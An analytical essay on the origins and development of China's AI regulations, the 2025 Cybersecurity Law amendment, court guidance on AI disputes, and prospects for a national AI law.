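The algorithm rules' controls on recommended content go back to a dispute over Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the magazine *Caijing* that the app should not push values on its users and did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied within weeks that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website published attacks on recommendation algorithms three days in a row. The CAC later ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

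Sheehan argues that the Party mainly objected to losing control over which stories people saw, since it could no longer hold an editor responsible for promoting one. Article 11 of the algorithm rules addresses this by requiring manual intervention and prominent placement of content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on home pages and in lists of popular searches. The campaign began before the Cybersecurity Law took effect, and its demands had little to do with data protection.

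The provisions on delivery workers began with a magazine article. In September 2020 *Renwu* described how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, which together held 98 percent of the food delivery market, set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. In July 2021 the State Council called for better algorithms for assigning orders and setting pay, and seven agencies told platforms not to use "the strictest algorithm" when setting delivery times. The CAC's draft followed in August. Advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article had prompted the provisions, which is better evidence of their origin than similar wording would be. Article 20 now requires platforms to protect workers' pay and rest, a requirement with no equivalent in the three laws.

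The deep synthesis rules took their name, and perhaps their breadth, from Tencent, which owns WeChat and had large commercial plans for AI-generated media. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute argued that "deepfake" was an unscientific term that stigmatised a useful technology, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. State media had never used the phrase before. The Party's Central Committee still used "deepfake" that December, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 adopted Tencent's term.

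Sheehan could not establish how the term "deep synthesis" got into the rules. Tencent may have lobbied for it, or officials may have picked it up from the wider debate. The term may also have worked against Tencent, because it covers generated text and image enhancement as well as face swaps. Privacy was part of the earlier debate. A face-swapped video of two actresses went viral in February 2019, and within months lawmakers had amended the draft Civil Code to ban using technology to fake a person's likeness. So even where the deep synthesis rules protect individuals, the PIPL is not the only possible source of that protection.

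### Launching a chatbot

The table lists the main duties of a hypothetical company that trains a language model partly on web pages and opens a chatbot with user accounts to the public in mainland China. It also shows where each duty came from. Article numbers refer to the generative AI measures, and "content control" means the CAC's older rules on online information.

| Duty | Article | Main origin |
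|---|---|---|
| Have consent or another lawful ground for personal information in training data | 7 | PIPL |
| Collect only necessary personal information, and answer requests to see, correct or delete it | 11 | PIPL |
| Keep network logs and verify users' identities | None | Cybersecurity Law |
| Provide a way to make complaints | 15 | Cybersecurity Law |
| Improve the accuracy and diversity of training data, and set rules for tagging it | 7, 8 | AI rules |
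| Prevent discrimination in training data, design and service | 4 | AI rules |
| Uphold "Core Socialist Values" and avoid prohibited content | 4 | Content control |
| Stop and remove illegal output, and report it | 14 | Content control, Cybersecurity Law |
| Correct the model after illegal output, for instance by further training | 14 | AI rules |
| Label generated images and video | 12 | Content control, expanded by the AI rules |
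| Carry out a security assessment | 17 | Content control |
| File the algorithm | 17 | AI rules |
| Explain training data and algorithms to inspectors | 19 | AI rules |

Some of these labels are matters of judgement. The security assessment, for instance, rests partly on the Cybersecurity Law. The company also has duties on copyright and on minors' overuse of chatbots, which draw on other legislation. DigiChina points out that the CAC dropped a ban on discriminatory user tags from the final algorithm rules. The CAC later included a broader duty to prevent discrimination in the generative AI measures.

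If the AI rules disappeared, the company would still have duties under the PIPL and the Cybersecurity Law. But the security assessment and the filing are the steps most likely to delay its launch. A company that handles personal information properly could still wait months because its model gave unacceptable answers to political questions. Both of the September 2026 enforcement cases on generative AI services involved a skipped assessment.

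### Companies and the state

These rules give users and workers rights against companies. Sheehan describes a basic division in how China governs data and AI, in which citizens get meaningful protection from companies but not the same protection from the party-state. China's algorithm registry, for example, gives the public a little information about companies' algorithms and gives the state much more, whereas New York's directory lets residents see which algorithms their government uses.

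The PIPL is less one-sided on paper, because it applies to state bodies and limits their use of personal information to what their legal duties require. But they do not need consent for that use, and they do not have to notify people if doing so would obstruct their work. DigiChina notes that individuals may sue over violations, though it is unclear how far duties such as audits and impact assessments bind the state in practice.

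The AI rules contain no similar section on state bodies. They regulate services offered online, so they don't cover an algorithm that the police use internally to analyse people's movements. This division has affected delivery workers. The CAC required platforms to protect the workers' pay and rest, while the police often detained the leaders of their strikes.

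## The Cybersecurity Law as a model for a national AI law

The Cybersecurity Law is part of the legal basis for China's AI rules and a precedent for how China legislates on a new technology. The precedent could help predict future AI law even if no AI rule had cited the law. In 2023, Sheehan used the precedent to forecast a national AI law.

### The forecast

For much of the 2000s and early 2010s, Chinese ministries governed the internet through narrow regulations. As these accumulated, the state began drafting a broader law that would draw on them. This became the Cybersecurity Law, which Sheehan calls a capstone. AI rules seemed to be accumulating in the same way. Each covered a group of related uses, and when the CAC found one inadequate, it wrote another.

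Sheehan concluded that China was following the same blueprint for AI, only faster. A draft law could appear in late 2023 or 2024 and then undergo six to eighteen months of revision, which would put its adoption between mid-2024 and mid-2026.

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft AI law that year for submission to the legislature, though Sheehan warned that there were no firm deadlines. Chinese scholars at the time expected the law to build on the existing rules.

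The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on a single precedent, which was slow to pass. According to NPC Observer, the Cybersecurity Law first appeared in the Standing Committee's annual plan in 2012, as a backup project. The committee gave it a first reading in June 2015 and voted on it in November 2016. The 17 months between them fit Sheehan's range for revision, but the law had taken about three years to reach a first reading.

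Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) describes the Cybersecurity Law as China's first comprehensive law on cyberspace, but the law did not consolidate all earlier internet rules. The State Council's 2000 regulation on internet information services stayed in force, and the CAC later cited it in the first two AI rules.

The two cases also differ in a way that Sheehan's analogy doesn't account for. China had no comparable statute on networks when the legislature took up the Cybersecurity Law, but by 2023 all three laws already applied to AI companies. The better those laws work as groundwork for AI rules, the less urgently China needs a capstone AI law.

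### What the legislature passed

The State Council listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025). The council dropped the draft from its 2025 plan, which referred only to advancing legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI. That October, the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI.

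The amendment began as a bill mainly about penalties and consistency with newer statutes, not as a planned substitute for the AI law. The CAC published a first version in September 2022, before the State Council planned any AI law, and the bill still contained nothing on AI when the Standing Committee first read it in September 2025. Some committee members, local authorities and members of the public then asked for a response to AI's rapid growth, and the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee proposed the new article.

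NPC Observer lists the CAC (under its Party name) and the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission as the amendment's principal drafters, but lists only the commission for the original law. The CAC's formal role in drafting the statute had therefore grown, although the AI article entered the bill during the legislature's review. CAC officials attended the committee's September meeting on the bill.

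### Article 20, clause by clause

The state is the subject of every clause in the new Article 20's two paragraphs. The table follows the English text in Geopolitechs and adds the closest duty companies have under other provisions.

| Subject of the clause | What the state undertakes | Nearest duty for companies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms | To support them | None |
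| Training data resources and computing power | To promote their construction | Conditions on training data in the generative AI measures |
| Ethical norms | To improve them | Ethics review under the algorithm rules |
| Risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision | To strengthen them | Security assessment and filing under the AI rules |
| Application and sound development of AI | To promote them | None |
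| Cybersecurity management | To support new methods and use AI for protection | Network protection duties in the same law |

These clauses state policy and create no duties for companies. None of the penalty clauses that the amendment added or rewrote refers to Article 20. The last clause is largely an old one. The amendment deleted a similar sentence about new network technologies from another article and added AI to this version.

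An agency could still cite the clause on risk and supervision as the higher-level legal basis that a new departmental rule on AI safety needs. Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer quoted by Caixin Global, sees Article 20 as a foundation for such rules. The article is also broader than the PIPL's reference to AI, which concerns only personal information. But it doesn't name an agency to supervise AI or specify what companies must do, so it is a weak basis for heavy new obligations. Its place in the Cybersecurity Law probably helps the CAC, which coordinates cybersecurity work under that law.

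Some of the influence ran from the AI rules to the law. In *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence* (translated by Cowhig, 2026), the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng argues that the article puts into statute the principle of equal weight for development and security, which the deep synthesis rules and the generative AI measures had already established. A capstone AI law would likewise put earlier rules into statute, but on a much larger scale.

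### Higher fines

The new fines will probably affect AI companies sooner than Article 20 does. Under the old law, an ordinary network operator that neglected its security duties could be fined at most 100,000 yuan. The maximum is now 2 million yuan (about US$286,000) if the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026). For operators of critical infrastructure, the maximum has risen from 1 million to 10 million yuan.

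The fines for prohibited content matter more to chatbot companies. An operator that fails to stop and remove such content, or to report it, can now be fined up to 500,000 yuan even for a first, ordinary violation. The maximum rises to 2 million yuan in serious cases and 10 million where the effects are especially severe, compared with 500,000 under the old law. The generative AI measures rely on this law for fines, so the increase applies to them without any change in their text. The underlying duty concerns information that users publish, so applying it to text that a chatbot writes in a private conversation takes some interpretation.

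For violations involving personal information, the amended law mostly refers the authorities to other legislation, in practice the PIPL, which sets much larger fines.

### The national AI law in late 2026

China still had no national AI law in November 2026, but officials were again talking about a comprehensive one. There had been little sign of this at the start of the year. In NPC Observer's newsletter *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, Changhao listed the AI law among the closely watched projects on which the legislature's committees had given no meaningful update. In March the Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026).

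The tone changed on 11 May, when the State Council and the Standing Committee published their plans for the year. The State Council's plan calls for faster work on "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee's plan, as quoted in Legal Daily, is more reserved: the bodies concerned are to research and draft such legislation, and deliberation will depend on circumstances. The AI law is therefore a preparatory project with no date for a first reading.

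Since then, much of the public encouragement for an AI law has come from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency. In July its spokesperson promised to speed up the legislative process for the law, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said that China would accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin reported that Wang also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Beijing News reported in October that the Party's cyberspace commission, whose office is the CAC, had included AI among the basic laws to advance in its plan for 2026 to 2030.

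Three days after Wang spoke, the Standing Committee ended a session in which it adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists only one vote on AI, a vote to ratify an agreement establishing a World AI Cooperation Organization.

China is still adding narrower measures. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, submitted in August, has a chapter on autonomous vehicles (Xinhua, *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). On 26 November the National Data Administration published draft policy guidance on data for AI. Its twelve measures cover subjects including the use of data in training, payment for data and responsibility when data is transferred (Xinhua).

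### How courts manage without an AI law

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 points of guidance for lower courts on AI disputes. The court said China had no dedicated AI law yet, so courts should make full use of existing laws. The preamble lists eight statutes, including the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the PIPL, but none of the CAC's AI rules. The points on harm to individuals rest mainly on the Civil Code and the PIPL.

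The point on training data helps to settle what the PIPL's "reasonable range" for using lawfully public personal information means when a company trains a model. The court says that training within that range generally does not infringe a person's rights unless the person has explicitly refused. To decide what is reasonable, judges should consider:

- whether the processing is necessary and appropriate for what the model does;
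- how sensitive the information is and how its use could affect the person;
- the setting in which the person made it public, and what uses they could have expected.

The PIPL's exception for major effects on a person still applies, so a developer has a defence for ordinary web data but not a general permission to copy it.

For most other harms, the court applies the Civil Code's ordinary rule that liability depends on fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. When a chatbot defames someone, the provider is liable if it fails to act promptly after that person notifies it. This rule adapts one that the Civil Code applies to online platforms. It is more lenient to providers than the generative AI measures, which make them responsible as producers of the content. A company could therefore breach its duties to the CAC before it owes the victim damages.

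The court also lets victims of algorithmic price discrimination claim for their losses, which gives them a remedy where the algorithm rules set no fine. People whose faces or voices have been faked can seek an injunction before a lawsuit ends. The Civil Code already provided for this, as the Tsinghua scholar Shen Weixing explains in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026).

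Existing law did not settle whether AI output can have copyright or how to treat training on works without permission. The court left both questions out, and Li Jian, who heads its intellectual property division, told China Youth Daily that opinions on them had diverged widely. A new statute would be most useful for questions like these, because answering them requires choosing between competing interests, not just applying an old rule to a new case.

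### Did the analogy fail?

Caixin Global wrote in October 2025 that China had made a strategic shift from a single AI law, which had stalled, to provisions in existing laws. If so, Sheehan's analogy failed. The 2025 plan, Article 20, the traffic bill and the court's guidance are all consistent with Caixin's account. They also suggest that China changed course because it can deal with many AI problems by adding to laws it already has.

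The other reading is that the capstone is late. Official statements from 2026 support this, as do Chinese scholars who describe the same sequence that Sheehan does. In Legal Daily, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says that China is legislating field by field first and will write a unified AI law when conditions are ripe. The delay is not unusual compared with the Cybersecurity Law, which was adopted more than four years after it first appeared in a legislative plan. The AI law appeared in the State Council's plan in June 2023, so a similar pace would mean adoption in late 2027. The comparison is rough, because the two plans come from different bodies.

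Present evidence favors describing the national AI law as delayed. Only the forecast's faster timetable has clearly failed. But without a deadline, nothing can refute that description. A firmer test would be whether the Standing Committee schedules a first reading in its next annual plans. If it does not, and AI chapters keep appearing in other statutes, the case for expecting a comprehensive AI law will look much weaker.

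Even if China passes a national AI law, it may not combine the AI rules in the way the analogy with the Cybersecurity Law implies. The State Council is also pursuing separate legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. A short framework law that mostly promotes the industry would fit the official descriptions too.

### Do old tools make new rules easier?

Sheehan also argues that each rule gives regulators tools and expertise that make the next one easier to write, whether or not a capstone law follows. The main example is the algorithm registry, which the CAC created for recommendation algorithms and then reused for deep synthesis and generative AI. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their filings, they reportedly understood so little of the technology that the companies resorted to metaphors. The 2025 national standard was far more technical, though AI companies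 had helped to draft it.

The time from draft to final text only partly supports the lesson. The algorithm rules took four months, the deep synthesis rules ten and the generative AI measures three. If tools and experience were the main factor, the second rule should not have taken the longest. The speed of the third probably owes as much to the urgency that followed ChatGPT. Because the registry already existed, the CAC clearly did not have to invent a new procedure under that pressure.

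China may also be reusing regulatory tools that are older than Sheehan's examples. Dai Xin of Peking University told Legal Daily that the country's reusable tools come from regulating social media, online games and e-commerce. A future AI law may in turn reuse existing rules. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), which excerpts the same interview, recommends moving the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment into higher-level legislation when appropriate.

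The drawback of reusing regulatory tools is that they reflect the priorities of whoever made them. The registry is built around individual algorithms, and some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app. That suits a news feed with separate systems for ranking and filtering better than one general-purpose model. The deep synthesis rules had a similar problem. They already covered most generative AI online, but the CAC had written them with deepfakes in mind and soon judged them insufficient for chatbots. The CAC then drafted replacement rules requiring both training data and output to be "true and accurate", which language models could not reliably achieve. The final measures, which six other bodies also signed, were considerably less strict.

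The same problem could get worse as the risks change. In a 2026 speech quoted by the Supreme People's Court, Xi called for timely improvements to measures against loss of control over AI. A company could develop a dangerous model for internal research without meeting the registry's public opinion test.

Sheehan's doubts about the CAC's lead outside online content now look partly justified. The CAC remains strong in its own field and has helped to amend the Cybersecurity Law. But autonomous vehicles now fall under traffic law, the National Data Administration is writing guidance on training data, and the NDRC is making many of the public promises about the AI law. If those agencies also shape the AI law's text, it may rely less on the CAC's existing tools than the three AI rules did.
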